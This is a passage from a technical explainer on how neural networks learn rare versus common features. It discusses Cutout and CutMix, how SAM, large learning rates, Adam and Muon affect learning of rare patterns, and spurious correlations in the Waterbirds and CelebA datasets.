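Oh and Yun acknowledge that these settings don't exactly match the theorems' assumptions. In fact, they break the assumed order of speeds. With about 150 examples per class, the numbers are:

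| From fastest to slowest | Examples per class or squared length |
|---|---|
| Dominant noise | 125 |
| Common features | 120 |
| Background noise | 45 |
| Rare features | 22.5 |
| Extremely rare features | 7.5 |

The network should learn the common features much faster than the dominant noise, but it learns the two at almost the same speed. It should also learn the rare features much faster than the background noise, but it learns them only half as fast. From these speeds alone, we would therefore expect Cutout to fail on the rare features as well.

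A likely explanation is that this network can learn a feature partially. Suppose every feature and noise vector grows at the speed in the table until the network fits the example. In standard training, a rare feature then supplies 22.5 of a total of 192.5, or 12% of the output. In copies without the dominant noise, it supplies 22.5 of 67.5, or 33%. For an extremely rare feature, the share rises from 4% to 14%. An extremely rare feature in these Cutout copies therefore supplies about the same share as a rare feature in standard training, and the network failed to learn the feature properly in either case.

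These shares are rough, partly because the activation function in the experiment curves between 0 and 1, which favours features that are already ahead. But they suggest that Cutout can help without a clear gap between learning speeds, and that no sharp line separates learned features from unlearned ones.

This experiment measured the filters' responses to each feature, not the network's accuracy, so the accuracies of 90% and 97.5% don't carry over to it. Even a share of 12% would far outweigh a trace of strength 0.005. Chance overlaps between new and memorised noise would matter more, and the network would probably get more than half of the new rare examples right.

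### Tests on CIFAR-10

Oh and Yun trained ResNet-18 on the full CIFAR-10 training set. Test accuracy was 95.16% with random crops and flips alone, 96.05% with Cutout added, and 96.29% with CutMix added instead. The order agrees with the theory, but Cutout and CutMix differ by only 24 of 10,000 test images, which could be chance.

They then made 500,000 CutMix blends of cats and dogs at each of several proportions and measured how strongly each network favoured "dog" over "cat". The network trained with CutMix gave fewer extreme answers, which they interpret as a sign that it uses all patches evenly. However, it was the only one of the three trained on such blends, and training on the blends' mixed labels itself discourages extreme answers.

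Oh and Yun also examined which images the networks got wrong. They trained the networks on a tenth of the training images and tested them on the other 45,000. Other researchers had given each of these images a *C-score*, which is low for images that are hard to classify.

| Training | Mean C-score of the misclassified images | Lowest quarter below |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.687 | 0.615 |
| Cutout | 0.679 | 0.599 |
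| CutMix | 0.670 | 0.575 |

The errors that remain with Cutout are on slightly harder images, and those that remain with CutMix are on even harder ones. Oh and Yun conclude that the two methods teach the network features that are harder to learn. But almost any improvement that fixed the easier errors first would leave errors on harder images. The C-score also doesn't distinguish rare features from faint or complex ones.

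The individual images are more suggestive, because frogs with unusual colours were among the hardest images that the Cutout network got right and the standard one got wrong, or that CutMix got right and Cutout got wrong. An unusual colour is plausibly a rare feature, but Oh and Yun chose these examples for their low C-scores and did not count how many of the corrected images had unusual colours.

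### Removing one feature to teach another

CutMix may also help by making the network use features it could otherwise ignore, an effect that this model leaves out. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) analyses CutMix on multi-view data, in which most examples have several features of their class, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's work. It treats CutMix as removing some features and mixing in others. If the pasted piece covers a car's wheels, for instance, the network has to use the headlights, even if it could have recognised the whole car by its wheels.

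This can't happen in Oh and Yun's model, where each example has only one feature and covering it leaves only noise. The multi-view analysis also includes examples with a single feature, and for some of them CutMix weakens that feature and adds misleading ones. Covering part of a photograph should therefore help most when the network has missed a second feature that many photographs contain. If the only sign of a cow is its unusual left-facing outline, covering the outline can't teach the network to recognise it.

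## Optimisers that learn rare features faster: SAM, large steps, Adam and Muon

Augmentation changes the examples that a network learns from. Another approach is to change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Several optimisers make networks learn features at more similar rates than ordinary gradient descent. It is less clear whether the networks end up generalising better or just learn the rare features sooner.

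### Why gradient descent learns strong components first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the learning speeds for a two-layer network with no activation function. Its output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Training minimises the squared error. If the input numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the task depends only on the correlations between inputs and correct outputs. These correlations split into separate components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s.

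The network represents a component by the product of two weights, a in the first layer and b in the second. Gradient descent with small steps changes them at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where one unit of time is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2s, and it later levels off at s. Starting from u₀, it reaches s/2 after time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s).

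Two components with strengths of 1 and 0.1 both start at 0.001. The first reaches half its final value after 3.5 units of time and the second after 23. The table shows how much of its final value each has reached.

| Time | Strength 1 | Strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 3% |
| 10 | 100% | 7% |
| 20 | 100% | 36% |
| 30 | 100% | 80% |
| 40 | 100% | 97% |

Simulations that started from small random weights gave similar curves. A network with a curved activation function did too, although Saxe and colleagues expect that similarity to depend on the task.

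Rarity slows learning just as weakness does. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a model of classes with unequal frequencies, the strength of a class's component is its frequency multiplied by the length of its feature. A class that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to learn.

The linear network eventually learns the weak component, because the push on it, s − ab, depends only on that component's own error. But in the patch model, all the features and noise in a photograph share one loss derivative, so memorising the noise can permanently remove the push on a rare feature.

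### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the usual step with

W ← W − η∇L(W + ρ′∇L(W)), where ρ′ = ρ/‖∇L(W)‖.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This is meant to find flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Each step needs two gradients, so training takes about twice as long.

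Nguyen and colleagues analysed SAM in the model behind USEFUL, where every example has a weak feature and some also have a stronger one. They proved that, at every step early in training, SAM keeps the gap between the network's inner products with the two features smaller than gradient descent does (Theorem 3.4).

The uphill step causes this by partly undoing what the network has learned. For a feature v with strength β that occurs in a fraction f of the examples, it multiplies w · v by

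1 − 3ρ′ℓfβ³(w · v)

where ℓ is the size of the loss derivative. With the cubic activation of this model, the gradient along v is proportional to the square of w · v, so SAM multiplies the gradient by the square of this factor. Suppose the factor is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.99 for the weak one. SAM then reduces the push on the strong feature by 19% and the push on the weak one by only 2%. Relative to the strong feature, the weak one gains (0.99/0.9)² = 1.21.

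Gradient descent would give the same ratio if the weak feature were 1.07 (the cube root of 1.21) times as strong. The TADA paper by Nguyen and colleagues gives a formula for this number, but it has the weak feature's strength in both factors, whereas the calculation above has the strong feature's strength in the denominator.

SAM therefore slows the learning of both features in this model, but it slows the strong one more, so their speeds become more even. This agrees with Theorem 3.3, which shows that SAM takes longer than gradient descent to learn the strong feature, and that the weak one is still close to its starting value by then.

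The same thing happens to noise. In the TADA paper, Nguyen and colleagues prove that SAM multiplies the push along an example's noise ξ by

1 − (3ρ′/N) · ℓ · |w · ξ| · ‖ξ‖²

where N is the number of examples (Theorem 4.1). The theorem covers early training with a small ρ. It applies only to noise that a filter is memorising. In about half of the cases, the filter's random starting response to an example's noise has the wrong sign for the label. That response shrinks towards zero under either optimiser.

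SAM slows the learning of noise more than the learning of the rare feature, left-facing cows. At equal inner products, the reduction is proportional to the number of examples multiplied by the squared length. In the worked example, this quantity was 135 for right-facing cows, 45 for one photograph's noise and 15 for left-facing cows. SAM therefore narrows the gap between the noise and the rare feature, but with a small ρ it does not reverse their order. The network would still memorise the 15 photographs first, though by then it would have learned a little more about left-facing cows than it would without SAM.

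### Large steps and oscillation

Ordinary gradient descent can also learn a weak feature if its steps are large enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*. In their patch model, every example contains a weak feature and most also contain a strong one. The network minimises the squared error, so it should output exactly 1 for a positive example. With small steps, it reaches 1 by using the strong feature, which leaves no error to correct. With large steps, its output keeps jumping above and below 1.

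One might expect the jumps to cancel, but they don't. Take a single filter whose response to the strong feature is a, and whose output is a². Each step changes a to

a + κ(1 − a²)a

where κ is proportional to the learning rate. If κ is below 1, a settles at 1. If κ is 1.15, a alternates between 0.77 and 1.13, and the output between 0.59 and 1.28. The output falls short by 0.41 and then overshoots by 0.28. These errors have equal and opposite effects on a, because each is multiplied by the current value of a, which is larger during the overshoot.

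The filter's response to the weak feature is about the same at both steps, so the larger error outweighs the smaller one, leaving a net push of 0.13 towards the weak feature every two steps. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the weak feature was a fifth as long as the strong one. At that length, by this rough calculation, the response grows by about 0.3% per step, or a hundredfold in 1,600 steps.

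The training set had 16 examples, two of which lacked the strong feature, and the test set had 32 new ones, four of which lacked it. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 99.38% with a learning rate of 1.2 and 93.75% with 0.1, which is one error in 160 answers compared with ten. Guessing on the examples without the strong feature, of which there were 20 across the five test runs, would also be expected to produce ten errors.

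The theorem assumes that the output oscillates and does not prove that large steps cause the oscillation. It also depends on the squared error. With the logistic loss, an output can't overshoot, because a more confident correct answer always lowers the loss.

The weak feature in this model occurs in every example, so the strong feature's oscillation can drive it. That would not help with left-facing cows, because no photograph in the worked example contains both kinds of cow. Oscillation could help with them only if the response to the memorised noise oscillated too. Lu and colleagues argue that this can happen in a simpler model, where each example has one feature and one patch of noise.

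### Adam and rare words

The most frequent patterns limit how large the steps can be. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy problem in which each class k has one weight w_k that should reach zero. The loss for each class, ½w_k², is weighted by the class's frequency π_k. Gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies w_k by 1 − απ_k at each step.

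If the most common class has a frequency of 0.5, a learning rate of 2 solves that class in one step, and any rate above 4 makes its weight grow without limit. For a class with a frequency of 0.001, a rate of 2 removes 0.2% of the weight per step, so halving the weight takes about 350 steps.

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. A simplified version, *sign descent*, keeps only the gradient's sign, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step, however often its feature appears. With steps of 0.01, both weights in the toy problem go from 1 to 0 in 100 steps, but they can keep jumping around zero afterwards because the step size is fixed.

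A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so each token is a class. The kth most common word is roughly 1/k as frequent as the most common one. Rare words together make up a large part of any text, even though each one hardly matters by itself. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103 and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam made progress on all ten groups, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, made little or no progress on the rarest ones.

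They then produced the same gap in images, where the two optimisers usually perform about equally well. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each to the ten classes of MNIST, which have about 5,000 images each. They made the new classes by putting a barcode in the corner of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, which were half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. The gap also appeared with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet when they made the frequency of the kth most common class proportional to 1/k.

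The gap remained when every step used all the examples, so random batches are not the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, which supports the explanation based on class frequency. Kunstner and colleagues don't claim that class frequency is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

These results all concern the training loss, so they don't show whether Adam learned features of the rare classes or memorised the examples. In the patch model, by contrast, gradient descent fits the rare examples easily by using their noise. Kunstner and colleagues note an exception when all the inputs are almost perpendicular to one another. Gradient descent then fits rare classes as fast as common ones, because it learns each example separately. This connects the two cases, since the noise vectors in the patch model are also almost perpendicular to one another.

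### How Muon evens out a matrix

Adam rescales each weight separately, whereas *Muon*, an optimiser that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, rescales a whole matrix of weights at once. Any matrix G can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern links an input direction v to an output direction u. The u's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The numbers s, called singular values, give the size of each pattern. Muon takes the gradient, averaged over recent steps, and sets every non-zero singular value to one:

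W ← W − η(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …)

In practice it approximates this with a few matrix multiplications.

Muon's difference from Adam shows up in a two-by-two matrix that has to store two facts, one nine times as common as the other. Suppose first that each fact has its own row and column. Ignoring its overall sign, the gradient then has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.1). Sign descent and Muon both turn these rows into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each method learns the two facts at the same rate.

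Now suppose both facts use all four entries. The common fact has the pattern (½, ½), (½, ½) and the rare fact has the pattern (½, −½), (−½, ½). Adding 0.9 of the first to 0.1 of the second gives (0.5, 0.4), (0.4, 0.5). All four numbers are positive, so sign descent changes every entry by the same amount, and the rare fact disappears from the update.

| Update | Common fact | Rare fact |
|---|---|---|
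| Gradient descent | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent, separate entries | 1 | 1 |
| Sign descent, shared entries | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, either case | 1 | 1 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They consider a matrix that stores facts represented by perpendicular vectors and is trained with a single large step. In their example, a fifth of the 999 facts make up 80% of the data. By their formulas, when gradient descent gives the common facts a probability of 90%, it gives the rare ones less than 0.2%. Muon gives all the facts close to 90%. With sign descent, all the facts may reach 90%, or the worst-learned fact may get no more than about a third, depending on the vectors.

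### Recalling facts about rarely mentioned people

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented people, such as where they were born or which company they worked for. Some people appeared in the training set far more often than others. The table shows the share of answers whose first token was correct for three of the rarer groups.

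| Training examples per person | Steps | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,000 | 85.4% | 31.2% | 15.6% |
| 96 | 5,000 | 99.6% | 93.6% | 31.4% |
| 96 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 42.2% |
| 24 | 2,000 | 38.6% | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| 24 | 5,000 | 96.4% | 29.8% | 14.8% |
| 24 | 10,000 | 100% | 89.0% | 29.4% |
| 6 | 2,000 | 14.0% | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| 6 | 5,000 | 32.0% | 11.0% | 8.4% |
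| 6 | 10,000 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 12.6% |

At each checkpoint, Muon does about as well on people with a given number of examples as Adam does on people with four times as many, or somewhat better. After 5,000 steps, for instance, Muon is at 96.4% for people with 24 examples, and Adam is at 93.6% for people with 96 examples.

Most of Muon's advantage came from the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content from one token to another. When Wang and colleagues used Muon only for these, accuracy on the rarest people was still 95.4% after 10,000 steps. When they used it only for the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, accuracy was 28.6%, hardly better than with Adam. Earlier research had found that language models store facts in the first group, which supports the explanation.

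This experiment tests memory, however. An invented person's name gives no clue to their birthplace, so the model has no shared feature to learn and can only store the answer. The experiment shows that Muon stores rare facts sooner, which is useful in itself, but it can't show that Muon learns rare features that generalise to new examples.

### Tests on new examples

Vasudeva and colleagues did measure accuracy on new examples. They trained ResNets on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which the common classes had 20 times as many images as the rare ones, and compared Muon with a sign-based optimiser and with gradient descent rescaled to a fixed step length. All three did about equally well on the common classes, but Muon did better on the rare ones, especially early in training. In small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, Muon's accuracy on held-out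 stories rose faster than that of SGD or Adam for both frequent and rare tokens.

They explain the head start by analysing a one-layer linear model with squared error and a version of Muon that doesn't average over past steps. Each class has a component that must reach a target value. Gradient descent approaches each target at a rate that increases with the frequency of the class, whereas the simplified Muon moves every component at the same constant speed until it reaches its target.

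In one example, three classes have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When Muon has fully learned the rarest class, it is 77% of the way to learning the most common one. When gradient descent is 77% of the way to learning the most common class, it is only 53% of the way to learning the rarest. Rescaling gradient descent makes it faster but doesn't change its path.

### The curvature explanation

Another explanation for Muon's advantage is that the loss curves less along its steps than along Adam's. In *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the effect of a training step into the reduction in loss that the gradient predicts and a penalty that arises because the loss curves upwards along the step. They compared Muon and Adam in a language model with 124 million parameters, at points where both had reached the same validation loss. The predicted reductions were similar.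 Adam's steps were also about as long as Muon's, but they pointed in directions along which the loss curved 1.76 times as much on average, so their penalty was larger.

This fits the explanation by frequency, because common patterns also produce more curvature. In Kunstner and colleagues' toy problem, the curvature along each weight equals the frequency of its class. If two classes have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and their weights start out equal, gradient descent mostly changes the first weight. The average curvature along its step is 0.89, compared with 0.5 along a step that changes both weights equally.

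To test the link, Wang and colleagues generated artificial text with increasingly unequal word frequencies and trained a small, nine-million-parameter model on each version. The table shows the average curvature along the steps, with Muon's value on the original text set to 1.

| Added imbalance | Muon | Adam | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.63 | 0.63 |
| Strongest | 1.25 | 2.38 | 1.13 |

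The difference nearly doubled, but the ratio rose only from 1.6 to 1.9, so most of Muon's relative advantage existed without any imbalance. The experiment measured only curvature, not how well the models learned rare words.

Muon may have other advantages that don't involve rare patterns. Huang (2026), in *Muon as a Residual Connection*, trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce a random matrix, a task without rare classes. Using Muon for the first layer cut the number of steps by 12%, from 13,054 to 11,535. Huang attributes this to Muon leaving the first layer in a form that the second can use more easily. But a random matrix has strong and weak components, so learning them more evenly may also have contributed.

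### Whether the gain lasts

In Vasudeva and colleagues' linear model, the gain is temporary, because gradient descent and the simplified Muon end up with the same weights. With the cross-entropy loss used for classification, the two methods end up with different weights, but the gain still came early. In an experiment with 20 classes of unequal frequency, the simplified Muon's accuracy on the rarest classes peaked partway through training and had fallen by the end.

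Adam often catches up with Muon as well. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle matched the label in every training image, and the digit matched it in 95% of them. On images where the digit was misleading, Muon was ahead early in training, but Adam eventually did about as well. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the two were about level after enough training. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Adam was slightly better on the hardest group. Muon beat SGD on all three datasets, so there is stronger evidence that Muon has a lasting advantage over SGD than over Adam.

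The recall experiment fits this too. Adam reached 94% on people with 96 examples after 5,000 steps, and 89% on those with 24 after 10,000. If the pattern continued, it would reach a similar level on those with six examples after about 20,000. Muon reached that level by 10,000, and other researchers have found it to be up to about twice as fast as Adam in general. Muon's whole advantage on rare people could therefore come from its greater speed, although three checkpoints are too few to be sure. If training stops at 10,000 steps, the model trained with Muon still recalls rare people better. A larger model may also learn rarer tasks, so a fair test should compare optimisers on models of the same size, as this one did.

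In the patch model, learning a rare feature sooner could have a permanent effect, but only if learning of the feature speeds up more than memorisation of the noise. An update that doesn't depend on frequency can speed up both, because each photograph's noise is rare too. Vasudeva and colleagues' theory doesn't cover memorisation, since it assumes unlimited data, with no individual examples to memorise. Their CIFAR results are more encouraging, because memorising the training images of a rare class would not have improved accuracy on new images.

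## Minority groups in image data

A left-facing cow is hard for a network to classify because the photograph lacks the feature the network has learned. In many real datasets, rare examples also contain a strong feature that usually appears with the other label. Most photographs of ducks show water, and most photographs of woodpeckers show trees. A network can therefore classify most of these birds by their background, and it will tend to label a duck in a wood as a woodpecker.

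The bird is the *core feature*, which determines the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, which matches the label in most of the training images but doesn't determine it. The images whose background doesn't match the label form the *minority groups*.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on this problem uses the same two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In CelebA's photographs of celebrities, it has to tell whether the person is blond. The spurious feature is gender, because very few of the men are blond. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list the sizes of all the groups:

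| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

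*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, usually the smallest one. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset in the standard way. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group accuracy was only 60.0% and 41.1%. The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so training accuracy again didn't show the failure.

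Unlike in the cow example, the core feature in Waterbirds is common, since every image contains a bird and more than a thousand contain a waterbird. But images that the network can't classify by their background are rare.

### Why the network learns the background first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the background to get ahead. At the start of training, every image has a loss derivative of about one half. All the images push the response to the bird in the same direction. For the background, a share α of the images (the majority) push one way and the remaining 1 − α push the other way, which leaves a net share of 2α − 1. The two contributions to the output therefore start to grow at the rates

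β_c/2 for the core feature and β_s(2α − 1)/2 for the spurious one.

The strength β measures how much an update on one image changes the output for other images with the same feature, so a feature that is easier for the network has a larger β. The network learns the spurious feature faster if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

In Waterbirds, α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. On an image of a waterbird on land, the background and the bird contribute to the output with opposite signs. If the condition holds, the output first moves towards the wrong label, and the loss on that image rises above its starting value of 0.69 while the loss on majority images falls.

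The theorem assumes a network so wide that its response to a small change in the weights stays the same throughout training. It also assumes that separate parts of the network, which share no weights, process the bird and the background, and that each feature is equally strong in every image. An extension allows the strengths to vary, and then the loss rises first on the minority images with the most prominent backgrounds. The result describes an average over random starting weights. It holds only for an initial period of unspecified length, so it doesn't rule out the core feature catching up later.

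A second formula in the paper, which relies on an approximation, describes how the growth of the core feature starts to slow down. The slowing is proportional to

β_c² + β_c β_s(2α − 1)²

and the second term is there only because of the background. With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.95, the growth slows 2.6 times as fast as it would without a spurious feature.

Fazla and Hashemi tested the condition on a linear model with two inputs, β_c times the label and β_s times the spurious attribute. They report that the behaviour of the minority loss changes where the condition predicts. In this model, however, the growth rates should depend on β_c² and β_s², because a larger input increases both the gradient and the output. The change should then come where β_s²(2α − 1) equals β_c². The two versions are hard to tell apart at α = 0.95, where the change comes at β_s/β_c = 1.11 under the original condition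 and 1.05 under the squared one. At α = 0.6 the ratios are 5 and 2.2.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, during training, showed it images of landbirds on land, either whole or with only the bird or only the background visible. The network's output settled much sooner for the background alone than for the bird alone. This is the most direct evidence that a real network learns the two at different speeds, although it covers only one group of images.

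### How the background weakens the push on the bird

Once the network can classify most images by their background, it learns the features of the birds more slowly. This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case where every example of a class contains one feature and only some also contain a second. In that case, the more frequent feature slows the learning of the less frequent one.

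The group sizes of Waterbirds give an idea of how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has learned only the background, which adds b to the margin of the 4,555 majority images and subtracts b from that of the 240 minority images. The average loss is lowest at b = ln(4,555/240), or about 2.9. The loss derivative is then 0.05 for each majority image and 0.95 for each minority image. At the start, the total push on the response to the bird was 4,795 × 0.5, or about 2,400. It is now

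4,555 × 0.05 + 240 × 0.95 ≈ 456,

about a fifth of what it was. Half of this comes from the minority images, although they are only 5% of the data. If the network memorises them, that half disappears. The minority images then no longer hold back the response to the background either, so it can grow further and reduce the other half.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined this idea in *Gradient Starvation*. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's response to the second at the end of training. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker in a linearised network with two classes, cross-entropy loss and weight decay, when the features overlap slightly in the training examples. Their proof doesn't show that the response to the weaker feature falls to zero.

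Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clusters of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the clusters, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the clusters, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

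*Spectral decoupling* replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. With a penalty of (0.1/2)z², for example, the total loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, where the derivative of the logistic loss still has a magnitude of 0.16. Using the background to increase confidence beyond that margin would raise the total loss. Mixed labels also limit confidence, as the section on Mixup explained.

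Relying on the background often works well on average. In Waterbirds, it gives the right answer for 95% of the training images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for regression that using a spurious feature can lower the error on new data from the same source as the training set. Relying on such a feature does harm in particular groups, or on data where its correlation with the label is weaker.

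### Simple features and complex ones

How quickly a network learns a feature also depends on how complex the feature is. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten digit on top and a CIFAR-10 photograph below. Images in one class always paired a zero with a car, and images in the other always paired a one with a truck, so either part was enough to identify the class.

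After training, Shah and colleagues swapped either the digits or the photographs at random between test images. Swapping the digits reduced the network to guessing, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference, so the network's output depended only on the digit. For artificial data, the researchers measured a feature's complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes with it. Networks again relied on the simplest feature, even when it could predict only 95% of the labels and the more complex ones could predict all of them. Training ensembles didn't solve the problem.

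In the digit images, both features are equally common, and every image can be classified without the photograph. No group of images corresponds to the 240 birds on the wrong background, so this is an extreme case of starvation that doesn't involve rarity. The test also measures only the output, so the result would be the same if the network had detectors for cars and trucks in its inner layers but gave them no weight at the end.

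Differences in complexity between groups' images can cause harm even without a spurious feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on a group whose images are more complex for that network, even if the groups are equally large.

### How the network fits the minority images

A network that relies on the background still has to fit the 240 images in which the background is misleading. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that large networks memorise these images, and that training favours whichever solution requires the least memorisation.

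In one experiment, networks of different sizes were trained on CelebA, with each group given the same total weight in the loss. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst group. Larger networks fitted all the training images, and their worst-group error rose above 60%, even though their average error fell.

To explain this, they analysed a linear classifier whose input is one core number, one spurious number and a long vector of noise. Gradient descent approaches the classifier with the smallest weights among all those that fit the training data. Memorising an example through its noise increases the sum of squared weights by an amount proportional to 1 divided by the squared length of the noise. A classifier that uses the spurious number has to memorise the minority, while one that uses the core number has to memorise every example in which that number is misleading. In this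 model, the core number is much noisier than the spurious one.

The theorem requires at least 100 minority examples, and no more than one example in 2,001 can be from the minority, so the dataset must have at least 200,100 examples. With the least noise that the theorem allows, the core number has the wrong sign in about 16% of them, or roughly 32,000. The classifier would have to memorise these if it used the core number, but only the 100 minority examples if it used the spurious one. It therefore uses the spurious number and gets at least two thirds of the new examples in its worst group wrong. In Waterbirds the minority is one in 20, so the theorem doesn't apply, but simulations with a minority of one in ten showed the same pattern.

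This explanation concerns the solution that training reaches, not which feature the network learns first. Memorisation also plays the opposite role to the one it played in the cow example. There, the noise had a squared length of 45, which made the rare photographs easy to memorise, so the network memorised them. Here, the squared length is at most about 0.6 for a training set of this size, which makes memorising hard, so the classifier relies on the spurious feature.

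The two accounts predict different effects from removing common examples. With fewer right-facing cows, the network would still have only 15 left-facing ones to outweigh the noise. If the problem is the background, however, removing majority images should help, because those images make the background useful. Sagawa and colleagues found that it did help. They discarded CelebA images at random until all four groups were as small as the group of blond men, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

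Preventing memorisation isn't enough by itself. In the 2019 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues also used weight decay thousands of times stronger than usual, so the network could no longer fit every training image. With standard training, the network then classified only 35.7% of the worst group correctly on the Waterbirds training set and 21.3% on new images. It did not learn to classify the minority images by the bird. This suggests that memorisation isn't the sole cause of the failure, although such strong weight decay also limits the learning of features.

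### Unlearned or underweighted

The main objection to the starvation account is that the network often learns the core feature but gives it too little weight. Suppose the last layer receives a signal of +1 for "waterbird" from the bird and −1 from a land background. If it weights the bird by 1 and the background by 2, the total is −1, and the network misclassifies the waterbird even though it detected the bird's features correctly.

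A network that had learned nothing about birds would get almost every new waterbird on land wrong, because the background suggests the wrong answer. An accuracy of 60% is therefore well above what the background alone would give. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training after a few epochs, accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%. Memorising training images can't explain the rise from 6.7% to 60.0% on new images, so the network must have come to use the bird more as training went on.

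In CelebA, the network needs the core feature to do well even on the majority. Three quarters of the women are not blond, so a network that used only gender would do best by always answering "not blond", which is correct for 85% of the training images. The measured average accuracy of 94.8% shows that the network had learned to recognise blond hair, at least on women. Its errors on blond men must come either from the weight it gives gender or from having learned a version of "blond hair" that fits men poorly.

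Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson provided the best-known evidence in 2022 with a method called *deep feature reweighting*. They trained a network in the standard way, kept every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on separate images, with equally many from each group. The last layer only forms weighted sums of the features it receives, so it couldn't have used the bird if the earlier layers hadn't represented it. For Waterbirds, Fazla and Hashemi quote a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for this method, compared with 81.2% for their own standard training with balanced classes.

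Later work reported gains even when the separate images were as unbalanced as the training set, which was hard to explain. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues reported measurements that contradicted their first hypothesis about why this happens. They had proposed that standard training makes the features of all training images in a class collapse to a single point, which mostly reflects the majority. The features of unseen images would still be spread out, so a new last layer trained on them could find a better boundary between the classes. In fact, the features didn't collapse, even in training runs more than three times as long as usual, and the new last layer approached the predicted boundary extremely slowly.

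Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first training and for the retraining. Retraining helped substantially only when its images were more balanced than those in the first training, and it hurt performance when they were less balanced. A network with a retrained last layer did about as well as a network trained from the start on data with the same balance. The correlation between the two networks' performance averaged above 0.9 for Waterbirds but was weaker for CelebA, ranging from 0.35 to 0.93. A transformer gave similar results.

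This also explains some of the earlier gains. Unlike the training set, the standard Waterbirds validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, so researchers who used part of it for retraining unintentionally made the groups much more balanced.

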